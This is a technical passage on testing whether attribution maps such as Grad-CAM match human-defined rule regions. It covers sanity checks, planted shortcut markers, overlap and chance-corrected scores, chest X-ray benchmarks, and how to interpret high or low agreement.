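A different test checks whether the map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively across layers or in a single layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. A map that stays the same must come from the image, for instance from its edges.

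A second check used networks trained on randomly assigned labels. For an image of the digit 0, most methods produced similar-looking maps whether the network had learned real or random labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept the basic idea of the test but argue that the choice of task can distort it. If an image contains one digit on an empty background, any map has little to highlight except the digit. When they used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified version that keeps only positive signals) passed the test.

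The measure of similarity can also distort the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some of the image's structure survives the randomisation. For example, in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, where 1 means the same proportions throughout. But only 10.9% of the patches in the top tenth of one map were also in the top tenth of the other, and chance would give 10%. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative values, because any two of them get a high score.

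With a suitable measure, the test can expose misleading agreement. *FedXCrop* (2026) reports the test on 40 images of apple leaves for a network that detects crop diseases. Randomising the final classifying layer lowered the rank correlation with the original map to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's most important pixel had fallen on the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM's, but much of its map reflected the structure of the image, so some of that success may not have come from what the network had learned.

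Passing the test, by itself, is little evidence that a method explains the network, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass easily without explaining anything.

### Planting a known marker

The most informative test is to give a network a shortcut on purpose and see whether the map finds it. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles, adding a white 5 × 5 square to the top-left corner of every automobile photograph in the training set. The network classified 98% of test photographs correctly when the automobiles had the marker, but only 63% when they didn't. It had clearly learned to use the square. Birchfield then counted how often the peak of each map fell inside that corner:

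| Network | Test photographs | Gradient peak in corner | Grad-CAM peak in corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | Marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the marker | Marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the marker | Clean | 56% | 92% |

The last row is odd because the clean photographs have no marker in the corner. Birchfield takes the 92% as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector, since the network still relies on that corner when the marker is missing.

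The network may have learned that a white square means "automobile". An empty corner would then be evidence for "cat", so the corner would matter in every photograph. The drop to 63% is consistent with the network mistaking many unmarked automobiles for cats. But Grad-CAM might peak at the corner for another reason, such as the way this network processes the edges of an image. Editing clean photographs could help test this. If the network uses the white square, pasting it in should raise the score for "automobile", while swapping in the corner of another clean photograph should change the score very little.

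Either way, a peak shows where the output is sensitive according to the method, even if nothing visible there supports the answer. The gradient's 56% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it failed the other 44% of the time. This also complicates the comparison with a rule, because if the rule region happened to include that corner, the agreement score would count an empty patch of background as relevant evidence.

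Grad-CAM's good result does not carry over to other networks. The chest X-ray tutorial also plants a marker, an 8 × 8 square in one corner for pneumonia and in the opposite corner for healthy lungs. The network's accuracy was 100% with the markers and 67% without them. For one marked pneumonia image, *When Explanations Lie* gives the share of each map that fell inside the marker:

| Method | Share inside the marker |
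|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 |
| Input gradient | 0.26 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.02 |

The marker covers 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM did barely better than a uniform map. The tutorial attributes this to Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Occlusion had some advantage because its patches were the same size as the marker. This is a single image, and a share is a different measure from the position of a peak. Still, the reversal is a good reason to test a method on the kind of network and the size of feature that the rule concerns. Shortcuts that nobody has thought of are also harder to detect than a planted marker, whose position is known.

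### Why a language model's stated reasons are not internal evidence

A language model asked to explain its answer computes the explanation from the question and the answer it has already given. That computation can depend on different parts of the question than the answer did, so asking the model is not a reliable substitute for extracting the evidence from the network.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured the difference. Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank contains over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations, from two small Llama models. For each question, they calculated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the probability of the answer. They then had the model write five explanations, did the same calculation for each one, and compared the word rankings for the answer with those for the explanations.

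The rankings were not very similar. On a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's average rank correlation was 0.18 with LIME's importance estimates and 0.42 with those from a form of integrated gradients. The LIME correlation was almost the same for right and wrong answers. Yet in a small check across all the datasets, three annotators gave the original models' explanations an average of 2.92 out of 3 for plausibility.

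The low correlation shows that we cannot assume a model's stated reasons reveal which words mattered to its answer. It does not prove that the explanation is false, because an explanation can be hundreds of words long, and its wording may depend on parts of the question that need not affect a one-letter answer. The answer and the explanation could also draw on the same words in different ways, so even a high correlation would not prove the explanation true. The attributions for the answer are therefore the relevant evidence for checking a language model against a rule.

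Those attributions are uncertain too. When Admoni and colleagues used LIME and integrated gradients to rank the same five explanations by consistency, the two methods chose the same best one only about a fifth of the time, as often as random picks would match, although they describe the overall agreement as moderate. They also trained models to give more consistent explanations, but consistency improved mostly when measured with the attribution method used in training.

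## Calculating the agreement score

Given a rule region and an attribution map for the same case, a program can calculate how well they match. There are several formulas for this, and they can give very different scores for the same map.

### Comparing two sets of features

The simplest scores treat the map as a set. A cut-off divides the input features into important and unimportant ones. Let S be the set of important features, G the rule region, and |S| the number of features in S. Boggust and colleagues calculate three scores from these sets:

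intersection over union (IoU) = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

rule coverage = |S ∩ G| / |G|

evidence precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|

*IoU* measures how similar the two sets are. *Rule coverage*, which Boggust and colleagues call "ground truth coverage", is the share of the rule region that is important to the network. *Evidence precision*, which they call "saliency coverage", is the share of the network's important features that lie in the rule region.

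Suppose an image has 100 pixels. The rule region contains 20 of them, the map marks 15 as important, and 12 are in both sets. Then 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 pixels are in at least one set, so IoU is 12/23 ≈ 0.52. Rule coverage is 12/20 = 0.60, and evidence precision is 12/15 = 0.80.

Which score matters depends on what the rule requires. If the rule is that nothing outside the mouth should affect the answer, a network that uses only the corners of the mouth follows it, and its evidence precision is 1 even though its rule coverage is low. The seven-point checklist requires the network to take account of every criterion that is present, so low coverage would be a warning sign. IoU reflects both precision and coverage, but it also depends on the sizes of the two sets. Even if the 3 stray pixels were moved into the rule region, IoU would rise only to 15/20 = 0.75, because the rule region would still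 be larger than the evidence set.

### Scores that use the importance values

A cut-off discards the differences among important pixels. In the same example, suppose the 12 pixels inside the rule region each have an importance of 1, the 3 outside each have an importance of 4, and all the others have 0. Evidence precision is still 0.80, although the 3 most important pixels are all outside the region.

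The *pointing game* checks only whether the most important feature lies in the rule region. Here it doesn't, so the result is a miss. The hit rate is the share of hits over many cases. The test is useful when experts agree on where something is but not on its exact edges. But it ignores every other feature, so a network could score a hit while relying heavily on the background.

Another option is to add up the importance values aᵢ and calculate the share that falls inside the region:

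share of attribution = Σ aᵢ over the rule region / Σ aᵢ over the whole input

In the example, the score is 12/(12 + 12) = 0.50. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it "relevance mass accuracy", and *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) uses a similar measure, the "energy point game". The formula needs values that are zero or positive. Negative values can be set to zero or made positive by dropping the minus sign, and this choice can change the score.

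Rank correlation suits rules that put features in order of importance. Suppose a rule ranks four measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and the network's map ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. The Spearman formula gives 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Rank correlation is less informative when the rule is a plain outline, because all the pixels inside are tied, as are all the pixels outside.

| Score | Question it answers | Result in the example |
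|---|---|---|
| IoU | How similar are the two sets? | 0.52 |
| Rule coverage | How much of the rule region matters to the network? | 0.60 |
| Evidence precision | How much of what matters to the network is in the rule region? | 0.80 |
| Pointing game | Is the most important pixel in the rule region? | Miss |
| Share of attribution | How much of the total importance is in the rule region? | 0.50 |
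| Rank correlation | Do the rule and the network put features in the same order? | Needs a ranking |

Agreement scores from different metrics are not on a common scale. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, compared Grad-CAM maps from a standard image network with records of where people look in photographs. The maps had a Pearson correlation of 0.39 with the human records and an AUC of 0.74, where AUC is roughly the chance that a spot people looked at ranks above another spot. An uninformative map would have a correlation of about 0 and an AUC of about 0.5, so the higher AUC does not by itself mean closer agreement.

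### Correcting for chance

A score therefore needs to be read against what chance would produce. If the important pixels were placed at random, the expected evidence precision would be the share of the image that the rule region covers, which is 20/100 = 0.20 in the example. The corrected score measures how far the network gets from chance towards a perfect result:

corrected precision = (precision − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.75

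With a rule region of 70 pixels, chance alone would give a precision of 0.70, so the same precision of 0.80 corrects to only (0.80 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.33. This correction matters whenever the rule region is a generous bounding box. Rule coverage has the opposite weakness. Its chance level is the share of pixels that the map marks as important, so a map that marks every pixel has perfect coverage.

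Dividing by chance is an alternative to subtracting it. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, calculate what they call anatomical enrichment:

enrichment = share of attribution inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

An evenly spread map has an enrichment of 1. The researchers divide by the region's area because hospitals frame the chest differently, which would change the raw share even if the network behaved identically. They found that DenseNet-121, a conventional image network, had median enrichments of 1.55 to 1.67. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, had medians of 0.98 to 1.21, so its Grad-CAM maps were close to uniform. The highest possible enrichment falls as the region grows, from 5 for a region covering 20% of the image to 1.43 for one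 covering 70%.

Both corrections account for the average result of random placement but not for how much that result varies. If 15 important pixels are scattered at random, 12 of them will almost never land in a 20-pixel region, but if they form one compact patch, the whole patch may land there by luck. Attribution maps usually consist of patches, so a high score on a single image is weaker evidence than the number of pixels suggests.

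### Centre bias

Random placement is also too easy a baseline when the relevant object is usually in the same place. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and the heart is in much the same position on every chest X-ray. A map that always highlighted the usual position would score higher than chance without depending on the image.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tests for this by drawing a box around the highlighted area and then moving it. The three controls shift the box, place it at random, or put it in the centre of the image. The box keeps its size, so any advantage the original box has over the controls must come from its position. Qiu compares the maps with 984 boxes that radiologists drew for eight findings, using the strongest control for each finding.

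When success meant that at least a tenth of the predicted box lay inside the radiologist's box, a control succeeded on every image of an enlarged heart, so that finding could not be used to evaluate the map. Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), beat the controls on only two to four of the other seven findings, depending on the method and the measure of overlap. On a second collection, Grad-CAM averaged 0.598 and the strongest control averaged 0.606.

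Qiu ran the same test on outlines drawn by radiologists to check whether the task was too hard for anything to beat a well-placed box. The outlines beat the controls on four to seven of the seven or eight usable findings, so the test can be passed.

Another control places the box at the average position of the correct answers. *XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models* (2026) includes it alongside random and central boxes, and concludes that if a method cannot beat these controls, there is little evidence that it uses the image. For a smile classifier, the equivalent would be a box at the average position of the mouth. If the photographs are all cropped the same way, that fixed box could be very hard to beat.

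### Cut-offs and region size

IoU, coverage and precision also depend on how many pixels count as important. In the worked example, a lower cut-off on the same map might mark 40 pixels, 18 of them in the rule region. Rule coverage would rise from 0.60 to 0.90, but evidence precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.45 and IoU from 0.52 to 18/42 = 0.43.

There is no standard cut-off for which features count as important. Boggust and colleagues use one standard deviation above the mean for gradient maps and the five most important image segments for LIME. For text, they add words in order of importance until those words alone produce a confident prediction. This cut-off is less arbitrary because it depends on the network's output.

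Qiu's results for CAM show how much the choice can matter. The cut-off here is a fraction of each map's range, and the last three columns give the share of boxes that reach a required IoU:

| Cut-off | Median size relative to the radiologist's box | IoU of at least 0.1 | At least 0.25 | At least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.9 times | 53% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.70 | 2.1 times | 59% | 37% | 7% |
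| 0.75 | 1.5 times | 59% | 36% | 6% |

Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.70 improves the results on the lenient standards but halves them on the strict one. A researcher could therefore make the map look better or worse without changing the network. This is partly because a box 5.9 times the size of the radiologist's cannot have an IoU above 1/5.9 = 0.17, however well it is centred.

The score also depends on how the box is drawn. It can surround the largest connected patch of important pixels, the patch containing the peak, or every important pixel. Switching between these changed the success rate at an IoU of 0.1 by 2 percentage points for CAM and by 22 points for PACE, Qiu's own method. PACE multiplies the CAM map by a second map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looks, which leaves scattered peaks. With the usual box, PACE had the highest success rate at that IoU, 64%, but it was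 the least faithful of the three methods tested. Its rank correlation with the effects of hiding parts of the image was 0.15, compared with 0.22 for CAM. The second map improved the match with radiologists by adding information that the classifier did not use.

Researchers can avoid a cut-off by scoring the importance values directly. *Attention IoU* (2025) generalises IoU to graded maps. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists rated heat maps on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated at 0.46 and 0.43 with mean IoU, and at 0.60 and 0.54 with the contrast-to-noise ratio, which measures how much brighter a map is inside the expected region than outside. The contrast-to-noise ratio, which needs no cut-off, matched the radiologists' ratings better in this small study, but those ratings are evidence of a map's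 plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

### Averaging and confidence intervals

An average over cases depends on how the cases are weighted. Qiu's collection has between 79 and 180 boxes per finding. At the lowest cut-off in the table, CAM succeeds on 53% of all boxes, but the average of its success rates for the eight findings is 48%. The average over findings is a better test of whether a network follows a set of rules, because it gives rare findings the same weight as common ones.

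A pooled average can also hide a change that affects most findings. Chapagai and colleagues trained their networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. DenseNet-121's pooled enrichment hardly changed between the first hospital and Stanford, even though enrichment fell for five of the six findings with enough cases to compare. The different mix of findings at Stanford cancelled out the declines.

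Leaving out the findings that a network missed can also raise or lower its agreement score. At Stanford, the peak of DenseNet-121's map lay inside the radiologists' outline for 54% of all outlined findings, but for 69% of those the network had reported. For the vision transformer, the same restriction lowered the share from 37% to 15%.

A confidence interval shows how much a score might vary with a different sample. Chapagai and colleagues calculate it with the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample reaches the original size, and then recalculate the score. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. Researchers should draw patients or images rather than individual outlines, because outlines on the same X-ray share one map. To compare two methods, they should calculate the difference between their scores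 on each resample, because both methods are tested on the same easy and hard cases.

This interval doesn't show the effect of retraining the network. Qiu trained each network three times from different random starting points and counted a finding as a success only if the map beat its control every time.

### Untrained networks and second experts

Random pixels and central boxes are baselines that need no network. Another baseline is a network with random weights. It has the same design as the trained network and receives the same images, but it has learned nothing, so its agreement score shows how much of the match comes from the network's design and the visible edges in the image. If the untrained network had an evidence precision of 0.60 in the worked example, the trained network's 0.80 would be much less impressive.

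*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) applied this idea to pneumonia, examining how random weights and random labels affected the overlap between saliency maps and radiologists' boxes. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2020) found that five of eight attribution methods failed a randomisation test on one medical dataset and two failed it on another.

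Passing such a test doesn't remove the need to score the untrained network. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised DenseNet-121's final layer, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was only 0.03. The low correlation is reassuring, but two unrelated maps can both lie inside a region as large as the chest, so the enrichment of the randomised maps would have been a more direct baseline.

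Comparing two human experts gives a baseline for judging the network's score. If two radiologists outline the same finding with an IoU of 0.5, it makes little sense to expect 0.9 from a network. The baseline can also depend on which expert's outlines researchers treat as the prediction. In Qiu's test, one group of radiologists drew outlines that covered a median of 68% of the area of the other group's. The humans won on seven of eight findings when the smaller outlines were treated as the prediction, but on only four when the two groups were swapped.

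### The chest X-ray benchmark

Those outlines come from CheXlocalize, a benchmark that Saporta and colleagues published in 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others independently did the same to provide a human baseline. These three also marked the most representative point of each finding, so the researchers could compare the radiologists with networks in the pointing game.

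Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. All seven matched the reference outlines significantly less well than the human benchmark did. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination, and its results were:

| | Mean IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall from the human benchmark | 24.0% | 29.4% |
| Findings with a significantly lower score than humans | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
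| Findings with a significantly higher score than humans | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Shortfall on lung lesions, the widest gap | 76.2% | 65.9% |

The gap was widest for small, elongated or irregular findings. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be partly responsible. It had 14 × 14 cells for X-rays typically 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered about 143 × 143 pixels and could contain a whole small lesion. The maps also matched better when the network was more confident, but the relationship was fairly weak (a rank correlation of 0.285 between confidence and IoU).

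High accuracy did not ensure a good match. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but its hit rate for them was only 0.355. The network may have used something other than the device, or Grad-CAM may have failed to show a thin tube properly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations using their scores.

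*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses the benchmark to evaluate AI models that process both text and images. It treats the human scores as a ceiling, but Grad-CAM exceeded the radiologists' mean IoU for two findings. For one of them, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), its mean IoU was more than twice as high. The radiologists' highest mean IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. A low human IoU may only mean that the finding has no clear edge, so the hit rate is often a fairer comparison.

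Newer networks still have lower hit rates than radiologists. On 520 findings from the benchmark, Chapagai and colleagues report a hit rate of 0.575 for DenseNet-121 (95% interval 0.529 to 0.619) and 0.381 for the vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists (interval 0.862 to 0.915).

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether agreement could reveal individual mistakes. They measured how well enrichment separated DenseNet-121's correct reports of disease from its false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Enrichment scored 0.48 at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence did better at all three, scoring 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69. Adding enrichment to an error detector based on confidence did not usefully improve it, and in Hanoi made it worse. Their rule covered the whole chest, so the evidence for a false alarm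 can easily fall inside it too. An outline of the disease would be more specific, but nobody has one for a new patient.

### Scores built for particular rules

Some researchers design a score around their own question. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained networks to find prostate cancer in small image tiles. Some networks used infrared images and others used ordinary photographs of stained tissue. For tiles containing cancer, a "concordance score" compares the most important pixels in a Grad-CAM++ map with an expert's outline of the tumour:

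concordance = 1 if the important pixels overlap the tumour at all, and 0 otherwise

Oh and colleagues varied the cut-off from the top 1% to the top 10% of pixels. The infrared networks scored lower at every cut-off, so they more often relied on regions without any tumour. This fits the team's finding that replacing every infrared tile with a single average colour barely affected accuracy, which suggests that these networks made little use of where things were in a tile.

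A score of 0 is informative, but a score of 1 requires only one pixel from the top 1% to touch the tumour. Each tile has 256 × 256 pixels, so the top 1% is about 655 pixels, and evidence precision could be as low as 0.0015. A map can also easily score 1 by chance. If a tumour covers 1% of the tile and 655 important pixels are scattered at random, at least one will hit it about 99.9% of the time. Real maps have fewer, larger patches, so their chance level is lower, but it still rises with the size of the tumour. Comparing two kinds of network on the same tiles keeps the tumours constant, but maps with more scattered peaks could still have an advantage.

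For rules about named parts, the score can compare graphs instead of pixels. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs of historic buildings. Its expert graph links 14 architectural elements to four styles, for example the horseshoe arch to Hispanic-Muslim architecture and the pointed arch to Gothic. One part of the system detects the elements in a photograph, and a small network predicts the style from the detections.

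SHAP estimates how each element affects the score for each style. The program uses these values to build an attribution graph, adding a link between an element and a style in two situations:

- The system detected the element, and it raised the score for the style.
- The system did not detect the element, and its absence lowered the score for the style.

This graph can include absent elements, unlike a drawn region. The program then takes the part of the expert graph with the same elements and styles. It calculates the edit distance between the two, which is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other. A lower distance means better agreement.

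In one published example, the system detected a rounded arch and, with little confidence, a trefoil arch. The attribution graph had six links:

| Element | Detected? | Linked style | In the expert graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | Yes | Baroque | Yes |
| Trefoil arch | Yes | Renaissance | No |
| Horseshoe arch | No | Hispanic-Muslim | Yes |
| Pointed arch | No | Gothic | Yes |
| Ogee arch | No | Gothic | Yes |
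| Broken pediment | No | Baroque | Yes |

The attribution graph has one wrong link. It also lacks two links from the expert graph, which connect the trefoil arch to Gothic and the rounded arch to Renaissance. A full edit distance would therefore be 3 (one link removed and two added). Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues describe their score as basically a count of wrong links, which would make it 1. Counted that way, the score resembles evidence precision, because leaving out part of the rule does not worsen it.

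The average distance was 0.93 with one element detector and 0.86 with a more accurate one. Penalising disagreement with the expert graph during training lowered the 0.93 to 0.55 in the best version but raised it above 1 in two others. These numbers would be easier to interpret with a chance baseline. The expert graph contains 17 of the 56 possible links, so about 30% of randomly chosen links would be right. In the example, 5 of 6 links are right, which gives a score of 0.83, or 0.76 after correcting for chance.

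The score ignores the size of each SHAP value, so a negligible effect counts as much as a decisive one. It also tests only which elements favour which styles, not how the elements should be combined. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tried using the expert graph as a classifier by adding up the detected elements typical of each style. This classified only 55% of the photographs correctly, compared with 87% for the trained network using the same kind of detector. The network must have learned something about the elements that the expert graph doesn't contain, and we cannot tell from the edit distance whether an art historian would accept what it learned.

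## Interpreting high and low agreement

An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the network's answer was right. Agreement and correctness can vary independently, so there are four situations, each with several possible explanations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | The network follows the rule; it uses a shortcut inside the rule region; the region is so large that most maps would match it | The network uses the right features but combines them wrongly; those features don't settle this case; the label is wrong or ambiguous |
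| Low agreement | The network uses a shortcut outside the region; it uses another valid cue; the attribution map is poor; the annotation is bad; the rule is wrong | Another object or the background misled the network; a shortcut failed; the map, the annotation or the label is wrong |

Low agreement is often unsurprising when the network's prediction is wrong, because Boggust and colleagues compute the map for the predicted class, while the rule region marks the labelled class. If a photograph labelled "moped" has a church in the background and the network predicts "church", an accurate map will highlight the church and miss the moped.

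### The eight patterns of Shared Interest

Boggust and colleagues divide the four situations further. They sorted classified photographs and beer reviews by IoU, rule coverage and evidence precision, and found eight recurring patterns:

| Pattern | Answer | Scores | Example: what mattered to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | Almost the whole box around a trailer truck |
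| Sufficient subset | Right | High precision, low coverage | A tractor's tyre |
| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | A helmet, for "snowmobile" |
| Context dependent | Right | High coverage, low precision | A streetcar and its tracks |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | A moped, which the network called a motor scooter |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High precision, low coverage | The faces of two dogs sitting in a shopping cart, for "whippet" instead of "shopping cart" |
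| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | The church behind the moped |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High coverage, low precision | A truck and the field beside it, for "harvester" |

The definitions of "sufficient subset" and "sufficient context" overlap, because IoU can never be higher than coverage or precision. If a map marks 4 pixels, all inside a rule region of 20, precision is 1 but coverage and IoU are both 0.2, so a correct answer would count as both. Evidence precision separates the two, since it is near 0 only when the network relies on the surroundings.

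The patterns describe where the evidence lies, but a person still has to judge whether that evidence is acceptable. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist the patterns for a melanoma classifier with a balanced accuracy of 82%. In some photographs, the network relied on both the mole and the skin around it. The dermatologist found these cases interesting because cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge, and wondered whether the network was detecting changes that doctors miss. In many other photographs, the network relied on skin far from the mole or on artefacts that appeared only in the dataset's harmless cases. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many of these there were.

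Both reactions are reasonable, but they depend on medical knowledge and on knowing how the dataset was assembled. The scores made the relevant photographs easy to find, but nobody edited the photographs to check whether the surrounding skin or the artefacts changed the network's answer.

### Digits with a coloured box

The clearest example of low agreement exposing a shortcut comes from Bang and colleagues. They added a 5 × 5 coloured square to the top-left corner of images of handwritten digits. In one version of the data each digit had its own colour (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on), and in the other the colours were random. They trained one small network on each version and made gradient maps, counting a pixel as important if its value in the map was more than one standard deviation above the mean.

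| | Trained on random colours | Trained on matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match the digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Most important pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Most important pixel in the box | 0% | 93.7% |
| Mean IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Mean IoU with the box | 0.001 | 0.222 |

When the colours match, the shortcut network is slightly more accurate. Its agreement score for the digit reveals the problem, even if nobody suspects the box. Scoring the box as a second region then confirms that the network's evidence comes from there.

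The sound network's most important pixel was off the digit in 30% of cases. It was almost never in the box, so in those cases it must usually have been on the black background. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because empty space can be good evidence. For example, closing the gaps on the left of a 3 turns it into an 8. But the rule region included only the digit's own pixels.

The other network did not rely on colour alone either. With ten digits and random colours, a network that used only the box would be right about 10% of the time. This one was right 46.1% of the time, so it must have learned something about shape as well. The pointing game largely misses this because it counts only the top pixel.

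### Smiles and the three similar networks

The biased smile classifier's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 66.2% on a balanced set of photographs. It was right on more than 99% of smiling people with black hair and unsmiling people with blond hair, but on only 15% and 47% of the two groups that broke this pattern. Bang and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on balanced data, and it scored about 92% on both test sets.

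Grad-CAM maps for the biased and unbiased networks were compared with a region around the mouth. The biased network's most important feature was never in that region, and its mean IoU was 0.005. The unbiased network's most important feature was there only 26.3% of the time, and its mean IoU was 0.175. The unbiased network's maps often covered the cheeks and eyes, which also show a smile, so the low hit rate alone is not a good reason to distrust it.

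They then trained three more networks on balanced data and scored each against five regions of the face. The table gives the share of photographs in which the most important feature was in each region:

| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% | 93% |
| Mouth | 84.0% | 0.2% | 39.0% |
| Nose | 2.0% | 54.3% | 29.8% |
| Eyes | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Hair | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
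| Skin | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Network A relies mainly on the mouth, B on the nose and C on both. The skin region includes the other parts of the face, so almost any map would match it.

A near-zero score for the mouth doesn't establish that a network is using hair; only the score for the hair region would suggest that. Network B's hit rate for the mouth was 0.2%, practically the same as the biased network's 0%, although Network B had no hair bias to learn from. The two experiments used different outlines and test photographs, so these figures aren't strictly comparable.

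It is also uncertain whether B uses the nose. Because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, a peak on the nose could partly reflect the upper lip or the creases beside the mouth. Covering the mouth and then the nose would help settle this.

Bang and colleagues suggest that such differences could help people choose a network. For instance, one could pick a network that doesn't depend on the mouth for places where people wear masks. This makes sense in principle, but a properly worn mask also hides the nose, so B would be a poor choice.

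### Finding the cause of low agreement

When a network gives right answers with low agreement, it is sensible to check the rule region and the attribution map before concluding that the network uses the wrong features, since either can be wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that are responsible for the label from the features that influence a model's prediction. A rule region is a human account of the first set, and an attribution map is an estimate of the second.

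A bad annotation is usually the easiest problem to find. A machine-learning researcher working with Boggust and colleagues examined beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about appearance. Among the correct predictions with low agreement, the researcher found reviews with missing or wrong markings that had gone unnoticed in an earlier analysis. A second annotator can check such cases by marking them again without seeing the network's map. If the score rises, the first annotation was at least part of the problem.

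To find out whether the map is at fault, researchers can try the attribution method on images where they know which parts could have helped the network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every kind appears on the same set of backgrounds, so the background can't help predict the shape. The networks tested were about 99% accurate, so if a map for one of them highlights mostly background, the method is probably wrong. Comparing a map with an outline of a bird in an ordinary photograph wouldn't support the same conclusion, because the network may well be using the trees behind the bird. Even in the artificial images, a map that covers only part of a shape may be right, since one corner can be enough to rule out a circle.

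If the annotation and the map both seem sound, the network may be using a shortcut. The direct test is to add the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a "spurious score" for a cue that is linked to class j:

spurious score = P(answer is j after adding the cue | answer was not j before)

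One of their cues was a hospital tag on hand X-rays, which they linked to the pre-puberty group in a task with five bone-age groups. If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 other X-rays into that group, the score is 0.9. They treated a network as dependent on a cue if the score was above 0.85, and as not dependent on it if the score was below 0.1.

This test is necessary even when the map highlights a suspicious object. Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps could suggest reliance on a cue when the spurious score showed that the network didn't use it. The maps were also poor at revealing less visible cues, such as a blurred background. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations tested helped people detect a shortcut they hadn't been told about. A low agreement score can therefore be a reason to look for a shortcut, but someone has to guess what the shortcut is before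 this test can confirm it.

The spurious score can't distinguish a shortcut from a valid alternative cue, because either can change the network's answer. Suppose the rule for identifying a sport names the players, but a network uses the lines on the court, which are often a good way to identify a game. Testing the network on cases where the cue and the rule point to different answers, such as the same game on an unmarked surface, shows whether it still gets them right. How much a failure matters depends on where people will use the network. The link between cheeks and smiling should hold almost anywhere because smiling moves the cheeks, but the link between hair colour and smiling came from one collection of photographs.

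The remaining possibility is that the rule is wrong. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024), which compares a network's confusions with human categories instead of comparing pixels, gives a good example. For one small photograph, a network divided its probability among "shark", "whale" and "dolphin". The official scheme puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, so this counted as confusion across categories. But gills and blowholes are hardly visible at that size, and "large ocean animals" might be a better category for the task.

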